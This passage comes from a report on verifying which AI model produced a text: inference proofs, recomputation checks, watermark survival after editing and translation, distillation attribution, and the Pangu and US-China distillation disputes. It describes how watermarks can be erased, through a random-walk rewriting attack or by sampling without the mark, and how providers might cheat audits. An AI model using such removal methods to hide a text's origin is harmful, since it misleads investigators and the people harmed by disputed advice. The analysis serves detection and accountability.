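The proof with 315 samples took over an hour for a reply with ten visible tokens, plus hidden instructions and 116 tokens of hidden reasoning. The version with 153 samples relies on a client or auditor to supply a random seed after the provider has committed to the reply. This makes private retries much less useful, but the guarantee is weaker, at about one in a million. The run on Qwen3-4B shows that the software can handle a larger model, but it used only six samples, which is far too few to catch a cheat reliably. Song's abstract gives a proving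 time of 1.49 seconds and a checking time of 10.1 milliseconds, but these come from tests of components.

Even the faster full proof took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. Song therefore suggests proving a random 1% of replies, which would roughly double the provider's computation. A provider that cheated on 1,000 replies would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping every audit. But 99% of replies would have no proof, probably including the pharmacy's.

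The results on false rejections are better. Across five models, Song checked about 1.85 million matrix and expert operations and 1.96 million rows of other calculations from honest runs, and all fell within the permitted error. Even with no failures in 1.85 million operations, the true failure rate could still be about 1.6 per million. At that rate, a proof with 315 samples could fail for about one honest reply in 2,000, far more often than Song's target of one in a million. The case for the lower rate therefore depends on Song's mathematical bounds on rounding error, which hold only if the chip's software behaves as specified.

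Song also found that a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, breaks this condition by rounding some intermediate sums more coarsely than the limits allow. With the setting on, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows from two kinds of operation on long prompts failed, though nobody had cheated. Switching it off and keeping the model's final scores at higher precision solved the problem and reduced serving speed by 1% to 3%. Recording the data for the proofs reduced it by another 1% to 13% on Qwen3-4B.

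### Running the computation again

A verifier who already has the model doesn't need most of this cryptographic machinery. Generating a 400-token answer takes 400 successive steps, but the verifier can check it in a single prefill because the whole text already exists. A FlashProve proof takes more than 70 times as much computation as that check.

TOPLOC, a 2025 method by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, has the provider save a compact summary of the largest numbers in the model's last internal layer. The verifier runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model and checks whether the resulting numbers are close enough to those in the summary. According to Song, the summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the pharmacy's answer would need about 3.4 KB.

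*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a statistical test. The provider states the weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed. The verifier then reruns the model and checks whether harmless numerical noise could explain any differences from the provider's output. If not, the provider probably used a different model or different settings.

The seed helps because it fixes the random draws. In the earlier example of Aaronson's rule, "grey" beat "overcast" by 0.41 to 0.32. Rounding might shift those scores, but not enough to reverse the result, so a reply that contained "overcast" at that point would be suspicious. If the scores had been 0.411 and 0.410, rounding could explain either word. Without the seed, the verifier could only say that both words were plausible.

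Song reports that *DiFR* detects a model whose weights have been cut to four bits each with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a random output from the altered model looks more suspicious than a random honest output more than 99.9% of the time. The AUC doesn't give the false positive rate at any particular threshold. For SVIP, a 2024 method by Sun, Li, Zhang and others that trains a small extra model to recognise the main model's internal numbers, Song cites a detection rate above 95% and a false positive rate below 3%. If the true rate were 3%, an honest service would fail about 30 of every 1,000 checks.

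Other schemes spread the checking among several parties. In Verde, several operators run the same job and a referee resolves any disagreement, so the result is correct if at least one operator is honest. The operators need software that gives identical results on different machines, which slowed one kind of inference by 58% to 98%. Another approach pays validators, who must also have the model, to rerun a sample of jobs, and makes them put down a deposit they can lose.

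Recomputation is therefore most useful with open models, or for a company that has hired another firm to run its model and wants to check the work. If the pharmacy's assistant used an open model, and the software firm had kept the full prompt, the settings and the seed, an independent expert could recompute the answer fairly cheaply. With a closed model, the expert would need the provider's permission and access to the weights. The provider could recompute the answer itself, but the customer would then have to trust the provider's report of the result.

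## Does the evidence survive rewriting?

If an expert recomputed the pharmacy's answer, the result might differ from the text in the email even if the customer were honest. People correct typos, drop a paragraph, translate an answer for a relative, or ask another chatbot to shorten it. Changing a single character invalidates a signature, while a watermark weakens as more of the wording changes. Traces of a model's style can survive a full rewrite, but a model that does the rewriting adds its own.

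### OpenAI's editing tests

In October 2026, OpenAI published tests of how editing affects its textGrain watermark. The passages were 400 tokens long, about the length of the pharmacy email, and the target false positive rate was 1%. Dolejš reports in *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou* that the detector found the watermark in 92% of passages before editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after synonyms replaced 25%.

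These rates give a rough idea of how much of the mark survived. At a 1% false positive rate, a passage has to score about 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. If scores follow a normal distribution, a detection rate of 92% means that the typical marked passage scored about 3.73 standard deviations above that average. The same calculation gives 2.74 for a rate of 66% and 1.37 for a rate of 17%. Since the signal grows with the square root of the length, one can also estimate how long an edited passage would have to be for detection to return to 92%:

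| Words replaced | Detection rate at 400 tokens | Estimated signal left | Estimated length for 92% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% | 400 tokens |
| 10% | 66% | 73% | 740 tokens |
| 25% | 17% | 37% | 3,000 tokens |

The last two columns are approximate, because real passages differ in how much choice of words they allow. Still, they suggest that changing a tenth of the words removes a quarter of the mark's strength, and that the mark in a long report could survive edits that would hide it in an email.

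Paraphrase and translation do more damage, and Rijo reports that they mostly remove the pattern. This is expected for translation, which keeps almost none of the original tokens except names and numbers, so the detector has very little left to score.

Google's watermark has the same problem. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) found that detection of SynthID-Text dropped sharply even after light paraphrasing or translation. It proposes a hybrid scheme, SynGuard, which ties part of the mark to the meaning of the text and part to the individual tokens. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so some of the mark should remain.

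### Why small edits do so much damage

A detector recomputes each token's keyed number from the tokens before it, so changing one token produces the wrong number for that token and the next few. Suppose each number depends on a token and the two before it. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens at random, all three are intact 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If the editor changes 25%, all three are intact 0.75³ = 42% of the time. Those shares are close to the estimates of 73% and 37% from OpenAI's results, although textGrain's actual settings may be different.

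If the random number depended on only one previous token, 56% of the watermark would survive changes to a quarter of the text, compared with 24% if it depended on four. But shorter sequences recur more often, so the software has to reuse random numbers more often or leave more tokens unmarked.

Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026), in *ClockMark*, try to avoid this choice. Their scheme picks tokens by a race similar to Aaronson's, with a context of one token. When a context recurs, the losing candidates continue from where they stopped, so the software can mark the repeats without reusing numbers. In tests with a multi-bit message, the scheme recovered up to 16 percentage points more of the message's bits from edited text than the best of 12 earlier schemes.

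*TTMARK* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) marks tokens in pairs, which gives the key more options to select from. An inserted word would normally misalign every later pair, so the detector can skip tokens, at a small penalty, until the pairs line up again. Skipping also gives unmarked text more chances to match, so the detection threshold needs to be set by running the same search on unmarked text.

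Some of the loss after editing may also come from detectors that use the surviving signal poorly. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied texts in which edits leave a fixed share of the tokens marked. With OpenAI's method of adding up the scores, the chance of missing the mark falls exponentially as such a text gets longer, but more slowly than it could. They describe a different test that reaches the best possible rate without knowing how much of the text was edited. The result is about long texts, so the gain for a 400-token email could be small.

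### The 800-token result

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported much more optimistic results. Even after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, a detector could still find the watermark from 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

The extra length helps, since 800 tokens carry √2 times as much signal relative to noise as 400 do, but the 2023 study's stricter threshold makes detection harder. Its false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) requires a score about 4.26 standard deviations above the unmarked average, compared with 2.33 for OpenAI's 1%. Chen and colleagues detected SynthID-Text in 71.8% of unedited 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but in only 50.3% at 0.001%.

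To roughly convert the older result to OpenAI's conditions, suppose a typical paraphrased passage just reached 4.26 standard deviations at 800 tokens. At 400 tokens it would reach about 3.0, and a test with a 1% false positive rate would detect it about three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's detection rate was 17% after synonyms replaced a quarter of the words. The older result therefore still looks much better after adjusting for length and threshold.

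The kind of rewriting probably explains much of the difference in results. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that paraphrases tend to retain short runs of words from the original, and sometimes longer fragments. Any run left intact keeps its part of the watermark. Replacing scattered words with synonyms can break up more of these runs than paraphrasing does, even if it changes fewer words. The 2023 study also used red and green lists, which can produce a stronger signal than a distortion-free scheme.

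Machine paraphrasing weakened the watermark but didn't erase it. When GPT-3.5 or a model built for paraphrasing rewrote 200-token passages, a watermarked passage still scored higher than an unmarked one at least 85% of the time. That is useful for sorting a large collection of texts, but far too unreliable to serve as evidence about a single email.

### Marked text inside human writing

Adding unmarked text makes a watermark harder to detect, even if nobody edits the marked part. Suppose the customer puts the 400-token answer into a complaint that totals 1,600 tokens. If half of the answer's tokens are fifty-fifty choices under Aaronson's rule, they add about 100 to the score. The complaint would then score about 1,700, just above the 1% threshold of 1,695, and the test would find the mark only a little more than half the time.

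Testing the answer by itself would work much better, since it would score about 500 against a threshold of 448. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore studied detectors that look for short marked spans inside long documents. But searching many spans creates more chances of a false match. If the detector tested 20 separate spans and the provider kept the false positive rate for the whole document at 1%, the threshold for a 400-token span would rise from 448 to about 469. The pharmacy answer's score would usually still exceed that, but an edited version's might not.

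### Can any watermark resist removal?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define a strong watermark as one that nobody with realistic computing power can erase without making the text significantly worse. They prove that no such watermark can exist if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the original request.
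- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the text good, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of which scheme the provider uses.

The argument is fairly simple. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers, wherever it started. A random pick has no connection with the key. The detector will therefore flag it about as often as it flags any unmarked text:

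detection rate after removal ≈ false positive rate

With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag about one in a hundred of the altered texts. The provider could lower the threshold for flagging a text, but the detector would then flag more good answers from other sources. Zhang and colleagues used their attack to remove three published text watermarks, including red and green lists, with only minor loss of quality. They expect the attack's assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, which seems right, since better models can judge and edit text better.

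However, the theorem is about someone who deliberately tries to remove a watermark and keeps going until it is gone. It allows for watermarks that survive limited editing, such as a customer fixing three typos, and it doesn't address how often people would try to remove one.

The second assumption fits some texts better than others. A student who needs an essay can accept any of a vast number of good ones. The pharmacy's customer needs an email that still gives the assistant's advice, and far fewer versions do that. This makes the watermark somewhat harder to remove, but a text with few acceptable versions also has less room for a watermark.

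### Most text is never attacked

Defenders of watermarking mostly accept that watermarks can be removed. Aaronson concedes that removal takes only a little extra work, and calls this the central technical drawback of such schemes. He cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that watermarking will probably still do more good than harm. If most people copy and paste machine text without thinking about the watermark, even a fragile one can identify much of that text.

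How well this reply works depends on what happens to ordinary text before anyone tests it. Suppose that 80% of texts reach OpenAI's detector unedited, 15% have a tenth of their words changed and 5% have a quarter changed. The detector would find the mark in

0.80 × 92% + 0.15 × 66% + 0.05 × 17% ≈ 84%

of them. If the shares were 20%, 30% and 50%, it would find only 47%. These shares are invented, and real ones would probably differ a lot between a school, a newsroom and a court.

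Adobe gives a reason to doubt the more favourable mix. Companies now routinely pass text from one model to another to translate, summarise or personalise it, or to apply a house style. The second model's rewrite can affect a watermark in much the same way as a deliberate attack, even though nobody is trying to remove it.

The second model may also add its own mark. If the software firm's assistant ran on an OpenAI model and the customer asked Claude to simplify the answer, the email could test negative for OpenAI's mark and positive for Anthropic's. Both results would be correct, but anyone who took the positive result as proof that the advice came from Claude would blame the wrong company.

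### Style after a rewrite

Much of a fingerprint based on word choice survives when the words change. When Sun and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the answers of their five chat models, a classifier trained on the paraphrases was only about six percentage points less accurate than one trained on the original answers. The differences also persisted through translation. Summaries kept much less of them, but still enough for the classifier to do better than guessing. The models evidently differ in what they mention and in what order.

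This is a better result than any token-level watermark can offer after translation, but the experimental setup made the classifier's task much easier. The classifier only had to choose among five known candidates, and it was trained on thousands of examples rewritten in the same way. The same model also rewrote every answer, so the patterns it introduced were common to all of them and could not be mistaken for signs of the source.

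An investigator would rarely know who or what rewrote the text. Two candidate models and three chatbots that the customer might have used to rewrite the answer already give eight possible histories, including the two with no rewriting. The investigator would need reference samples for each. A classifier trained only on original answers might do much worse, especially across languages.

The rewriter's own style also shows in the text, since the classifiers in *Beyond Via* could usually tell which of two models had polished an abstract. This finding and the results of Sun and colleagues suggest that a rewritten text carries traces of both models, with the original model more visible in the content and the rewriter in the wording. Which traces are stronger will depend on how heavy the rewrite was. A classifier that has to name one model may name either, so it would be a mistake to assume that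 the model it names wrote the original text.

Rewriting a text doesn't affect fingerprints that come from questioning a live model. An investigator can send LLMmap's queries to the pharmacy's assistant and get fresh answers, even if the customer's email has been edited. But those answers only identify the model behind the assistant today and don't connect it to the disputed text.

### One changed character

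Signed records and attestations can't recognise a partial match, because a good hash function makes every bit of the hash depend on every bit of the text. Changing one comma flips about 128 of the hash's 256 bits, and so does replacing the entire reply.

Cryptographic hash functions are designed to give similar texts very different hashes. Otherwise, a forger could adjust a false reply step by step and see whether its hash was getting closer to the signed one.

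Signed notes on files are easily lost, so OpenAI now also adds Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to its images. The equivalent backup for text would be a text watermark, which is much easier to damage than an image watermark.

However, editing a copy does not change the original. If the customer or the provider kept the signed reply, an investigator can verify it and compare it with the email to see whether the customer corrected a spelling mistake or removed the word "not". Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint allows that comparison. But it is hard to find the original from an altered copy alone.

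### Searching stored replies by meaning

A provider that keeps its replies can search them by meaning to find the original. A program converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone submits a disputed text, the provider converts it the same way, finds the closest stored replies, and reports a match if one is close enough. This is a practical version of Song and Shahabi's ledger that looks for similar texts instead of exact matches.

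Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*. They built a paraphrasing model that evaded several detectors, including a watermark detector, then searched a database of 15 million stored outputs for the originals of paraphrased texts. Depending on the setting, the search detected 80% to 97% of the paraphrases, at a false positive rate of 1% on human writing. OpenAI's 17% was measured at the same nominal error rate, but with different texts and different kinds of rewriting.

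The database was small by current standards. A large provider that returned a billion replies a day would produce 15 million in about 22 minutes. As a database grows, an unrelated text is more likely to closely match an entry by chance. The provider must then require a closer match to keep its false positive rate the same, so it will miss more paraphrases.

Common questions are a harder problem. Thousands of people might ask whether the same two medicines are safe together, and a competent model or a pharmacist would give them all roughly the same answer. A match would show that the provider's model had given such advice to somebody, but a search limited to the pharmacy's account and the week in question would be far more informative.

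A company that can afford to generate the text can probably afford to store it, even with the extra cost of keeping it searchable. A 300-word reply takes about 1.8 kilobytes, so a billion replies a day would take up 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 660 terabytes a year. The numbers used for searching might take up as much space or more.

Privacy is a more serious objection. The store would contain medical questions, legal advice and company secrets, often recognisable from the reply alone, and a single breach could expose all of it. Even a yes-or-no search could leak information, because someone could submit a guess and learn whether the model had given anyone that reply. Limiting searches to approved investigators would help. Short retention periods would too, but the provider might then delete the reply before the customer complained.

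Searching stored outputs also conflicts directly with private attested services, whose selling point is that the operator can't read what passes through them. Such a provider would have nothing to search unless the customer kept the records. The same applies to an open model running on someone's own computer.

### A test on equal terms

The published figures are hard to compare because they come from different models, text lengths, error rates and kinds of rewriting. A fair test would take one set of answers from several deployed models, at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens, and apply the same treatments to every answer: light correction, synonym replacement, human paraphrase, machine paraphrase, translation, and insertion into a longer human text. It would then check each result with the provider's watermark detector, a style classifier that could identify the author and the rewriter separately,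 and a search of stored replies.

All three methods would need the same false positive rate, measured on human writing and other models' text that had gone through the same treatments. To support a claimed rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, a method would have to produce no false positives in about 3,000 such texts. High detection rates on unedited text can't replace this test. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports 91% to 95% detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That would mean the text has more signal to lose in editing, but OpenAI's detection rate was also above 90% before editing.

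Outsiders can't run the watermark part of this test by themselves, because the providers hold the keys. Nemecek and colleagues note that about 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, which commits them to providing detection systems, and that Anthropic has promised a public detection API. Open access would make independent testing much easier, but it would also let people check whether they had removed a mark.

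The test would also need a sample of text from real disputes, with the original replies recovered where the people involved agreed. Comparing the two versions would show how much people had changed the text. Researchers could then weight the detection rate for each kind of change by how often that change occurs.

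## Does the evidence survive distillation and fine-tuning?

Rewriting changes one text, but a developer can also change the model that writes it. Suppose the pharmacy's software firm had switched to a cheaper model that another company had trained on Claude's answers. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. An investigator might want to know where the cheaper model came from. A test might also wrongly attribute the customer's email to Claude if the student has learned to write like Claude.

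A model can also have more than one ancestor. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model. A test of the weights should correctly identify Qwen as an ancestor, and a test of the writing style should correctly identify R1.

### How a student inherits a watermark

If a teacher model marks its text with Aaronson's rule and a single key, the same few preceding tokens always lead to the same choice between equally likely words. If "was cold and" appears hundreds of times in the training text and is always followed by "overcast", the student will learn to prefer "overcast" there. It will learn other preferences in other contexts, and together these partly reproduce the key's pattern, even though the student never sees the key. Distortion-free schemes don't prevent this, because they preserve the teacher's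 word probabilities only on average over keys.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much of the pattern carries over from teacher to student. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrote solutions to 5,000 maths problems with each of three watermarks and again with none. The team discarded faulty solutions, then trained a separate copy of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on what remained of each set.

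To test a student, they showed it each training solution up to a given point, recorded the token it considered most likely to come next, and scored that token with the key. They counted repeats only once, which left between 1.4 and 2.2 million scored tokens per method. The p-value is the probability that a student with no trace of the mark would score at least as high by luck:

| Watermark in the training text | Solutions used | Student's score on school maths | p-value |
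|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | – |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Aaronson's rule | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |

The student scored 64.5% before distillation, so the training worked and the watermarks did no obvious harm. TextSeal led partly because it had more usable training data. When the students trained on equal amounts of data, Aaronson's rule left the strongest trace.

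The exact p-values deserve some caution, because Sander and colleagues also report 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal, from what looks like the same test. The two figures differ by more than 70 orders of magnitude, though both are small enough to rule out chance if the assumptions hold.

The trace is also very faint. For Aaronson's rule, the reported p-value corresponds to a total score about 10.4 standard deviations above the unmarked average. Over 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens, the average score per token is roughly 1.007 to 1.009, compared with 1 for unmarked text. If the student's own writing carried the same bias, a 400-token email would test positive about 1.5% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. The test can identify the student from a very large number of predictions, but it would almost never attribute one of the student's emails to the teacher.

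Other student models learn much more of the teacher's watermark. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of LLaMA3-8B on text from a watermarked version of the same model. On the watermark test, the teacher's marked text scored higher than unmarked text 99% of the time, and the student's text did so 84% of the time. The test could therefore wrongly attribute some of the student's answers to the teacher. A watermark pattern is harder for a student to learn when it depends on more of the preceding text. When the pattern depended on two previous tokens, the student's figure was only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

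### Testing a suspected student

Meta's test requires the actual training text and the student's prediction at each position. A provider that kept the answers it sent to a suspicious account can run the test itself if the student is an open model. If the student is closed, the provider may have only the student's answers to its questions.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for whether a suspect model learned from a provider's watermarked text. The test scores the model's answers with 1,000 keys, including the provider's, and ranks the keys by score. If the model never learned from watermarked text, the provider's key should be equally likely to have any rank, so accusing only when it ranks in the top 5% should produce a 5% false positive rate. The actual rate was 4.3% for the median key, but between 23% and 26% for the worst key, depending on how much preceding text the watermark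 used.

The worst case matters as well as the average over 1,000 keys, because a provider that happened to choose a bad key would wrongly accuse about a quarter of innocent models for as long as it used that key. It could identify a bad key in advance by testing it on models that had never been trained on the provider's marked text.

Another approach is to alter the teacher's token probabilities so that students inherit a stronger mark. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that such a method identified students better than red and green lists, especially at low false positive rates. The comparison used 100 marked and 100 unmarked cases for each method. Even if a method produced no false positives in 100 unmarked cases, its actual false positive rate could still be about 3%, which is too high for a company that plans to screen hundreds of models.

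### Switching off and weakening the mark

The watermarks that providers use today come from the software that samples each token, not from the model's weights. Most sampling software doesn't add a watermark, so anyone who downloads open weights can produce unmarked output without deliberately evading detection.

The owner of an open model can instead train the pattern into the weights before release, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text. Xue and colleagues do this with a method called OpenMark, which trains the model and the detector together so that the detector looks for the pattern the model actually learned. It found the mark in 92% of texts at a 1% false positive rate. They then measured what remained after users with full access to the weights changed the model. These figures are at a looser false positive rate of 5%:

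| Change to the marked model | Detection with OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 300 steps of further training | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 steps of further training | 37% | 23% |
| Equal merge with an unmarked model | 57% | 34% |

Further training on ordinary text weakened the watermark, while further training on watermarked text preserved it. A trace that a student model picks up by accident probably fades in a similar way, perhaps faster, since nobody designed it to last. A student also can't learn more of the watermark than its training text contains, so paraphrasing or translating that text weakens the watermark in the student too.

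### Tracing a student to its teacher

Fingerprints can identify a teacher model even when its text has no watermark. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained students based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on answers from five possible teachers. Measuring how similar a student's answers were to each teacher's was almost useless for identifying the right one. It worked better to replace each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and train a classifier on the most common sequences. The classifier identified the right teacher between 51% and 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

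Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, made grammar much more informative. Their method, SCOUT, builds a profile of each candidate teacher from sequences of three to five parts of speech. It drops the patterns that all the candidates use at similar rates, then measures the distance D between the student's answers and each profile. Some candidates write in a way that is close to everyone, so SCOUT compares D with the average distance μ of the other candidates from that profile, and divides by the spread σ:

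Z = (D − μ) / σ

Suppose the student is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.28 from candidate B, so B looks closer. If other models are on average 0.36 from A and 0.29 from B, with a spread of 0.03 for both, then Z is −2 for A and about −0.3 for B. SCOUT picks A because the student is unusually close to A but not to B. If the gap between the best two candidates is too small, SCOUT picks neither.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that various groups had built from two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Most of these groups had used reinforcement learning (training by reward) without any new answers from R1. SCOUT picked R1 out of ten candidates for all 12 models, on each of four sets of questions. It also correctly found that the two Qwen models, as they were before distillation, did not match R1. With only five maths questions, it still identified R1 for an average of 10.7 of the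 12 models.

These 12 models all had their teacher on the list. In a separate experiment with 19 new students per subject, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 students trained on maths and 15 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT did not wrongly name another model for any student in either group. That is encouraging, but zero errors in 19 tries is compatible with a true error rate of about 15%. The cut-off for declining to name a teacher also worked less well with new teachers. For maths, SCOUT made 74 of 76 decisions correctly when its cut-off came from tests with the same teachers, but 58 when the teacher was new.

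SCOUT was much worse at naming the exact teacher when the list also included the teacher's close relatives. Further training could also hide an earlier teacher completely, so Jang and colleagues warn that a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used a model's answers.

### Why resemblance is not proof

Two models can resemble each other without either having learned directly from the other. Developers train on much of the same web text, and since 2022 people have posted many chatbot answers online. A developer who collects ordinary web pages will therefore collect some text in ChatGPT's style, perhaps including answers in which a chatbot says that OpenAI made it, without ever querying OpenAI's models. Also, if model B was trained on A's outputs, and C on B's, C may look as if it was trained on A's.

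*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with a copy saved before the suspected distillation, to distinguish new resemblance to the teacher from resemblance that was already there. In controlled tests, this identified the teacher at least 99.9% of the time. Without the earlier copy, the same kind of comparison was right at most 38% of the time, and in some settings never. The researchers mostly chose teachers and students from different American companies, because they thought most leading models might already have learned from each other.

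Reference-based methods rely on a copy of the model from before distillation, which outsiders rarely have. When Jang and colleagues gave one such method the wrong copy, saved after distillation, it identified R1 as the source of only 3 of the 12 descendants on maths. With the right copy, it did well on maths but poorly on conversation.

Models also resemble each other internally. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal numbers that seven models produced for the same inputs. None of the models descended from another, yet their similarity scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. An earlier method treats models as unrelated if they score below 0.5, so it would not have classed any of the 21 pairs as unrelated. Replacing the models' weights with random ones lowered the average score from 0.69 to 0.46. The models' shared design therefore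 explains part of the resemblance, and similar training probably explains much of the rest.

### Testing the weights

If a developer copies another model's weights and trains them further to make a derivative, a lineage test can look for what remains of the original. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the part of a model that determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. The test gives two models 60 pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and records how each model's attention changes within each pair. It reduces the main patterns in each change to a few numbers, then checks whether the two models' attention changes in related ways.

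Derivatives typically scored above 0.98 for similarity to their originals, and unrelated models scored below 0.22. Llemma-7B, a Llama-2 model with 700 billion tokens of further training, still scored 0.986. A test that compared the weights directly gave the same pair 0.505.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. A model that combined the predictions of three others scored 0.996 with one of them and about 0.79 with the other two. Tang and colleagues found that the formula AttnDiff uses for its final comparison can greatly exaggerate similarity when there are few inputs and many measurements for each. With 200 inputs and 8,192 measurements for each, it gave random, unrelated data a score of 0.976. AttnDiff also uses few inputs and many measurements, but its low scores for unrelated models suggest the problem wasn't severe in those tests.

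A lineage test requires the weights of both models. It also wouldn't show distillation, because a developer can train a student on a teacher's answers without having the teacher's weights.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented Pangu as its own work, trained on its own Ascend chips. HonestAGI profiled each model by calculating how widely the weights varied in each layer's attention components. The two models' profiles had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. HonestAGI argued that this was far higher than for other pairs of models and that further training would not easily erase such a pattern.

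Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation, saying that it had not produced Pangu by continuing to train another company's model and that the design contained important innovations of its own. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Defenders of Pangu also objected that the same calculation gave high correlations for models that nobody suspected of copying.

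That objection is serious because HonestAGI's method reduces billions of weights to one value per component in each layer, and models with similar designs and training could plausibly develop similar profiles. A correlation of 0.927 means little without knowing how scores are distributed across many unrelated pairs. But Huawei's denial doesn't explain the match either, and reusing code is different from reusing weights. Outsiders can apply stronger lineage tests because both companies released their weights, but only Huawei has the early training records that could show whether Pangu started from random weights.

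### The accusations of "industrial-scale" distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI set out a more detailed case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

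The agencies describe how the companies allegedly got access, including through resellers that hid who was making the requests and through subscriptions shared among developers. They also link particular companies to particular models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. For DeepSeek, they list 12 American models and nine kinds of capability, but without the account records, request logs or model tests that would let an outsider check the list.

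The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But two of those models came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of V3 and R1. DeepSeek did update V3 later, so the agencies may have described the period loosely. The mismatch doesn't refute the accusation, but it shows why the underlying records matter.

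Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals. This makes the general claim much more believable, but each claim about a named company and model still needs its own evidence.

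China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry instead attributed China's progress to self-reliance. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) points out that the foreign ministry didn't answer any of the allegations about individual companies, and that no company was publicly known to have answered them either.

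The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The US agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but complain that these companies evaded restrictions and broke the providers' terms of use. A perfect test of Kimi-K3 could show that it had learned from Claude's answers, but not whether Moonshot bought them through a false account or found them in a public dataset.

### What would settle the question

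Attestation wouldn't resolve these disputes, because it can show that a machine ran weights with a particular hash but not how those weights were produced. A model distilled from Claude and a model trained without any AI text would pass the same checks. A developer could also train inside protected hardware and attest to a hash of the training data, but someone would still have to examine the data to learn where it came from.

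In a dispute about copied weights, the best evidence would be the saved copies and logs from the start of training, which an independent examiner could compare with the suspected original. In a dispute about distillation, it would be the developer's training data and the provider's log of the answers it sent. If thousands of long answers in the training data matched replies to a particular group of accounts, nobody would need to infer distillation from style, and the account records could show who had asked for the answers and on what terms.

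Without the training data, the strongest statistical case would probably rest on an inherited watermark. The provider would have to show that it fixed the key before the alleged distillation, and that the same test rarely gave a positive result for similar models that weren't trained on its watermarked answers. A copy of the suspect model from before the alleged distillation would help a great deal, because the watermark should be absent from that copy and present in the later version.

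## How often is the wrong source named?

A test that rarely flags unrelated text can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags, even when no one is trying to fake a source.

Take a watermark test with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, roughly OpenAI's figures for 200-token psychology passages. Suppose someone runs it on 10,000 texts:

| | 1,000 come from the model | 100 come from the model |
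|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Missed | 200 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 45% |

The test is equally accurate in both cases. It does worse in the second because there are fewer of the model's texts to find and slightly more other texts to flag by mistake. If b is the share of texts that come from the model (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

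d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

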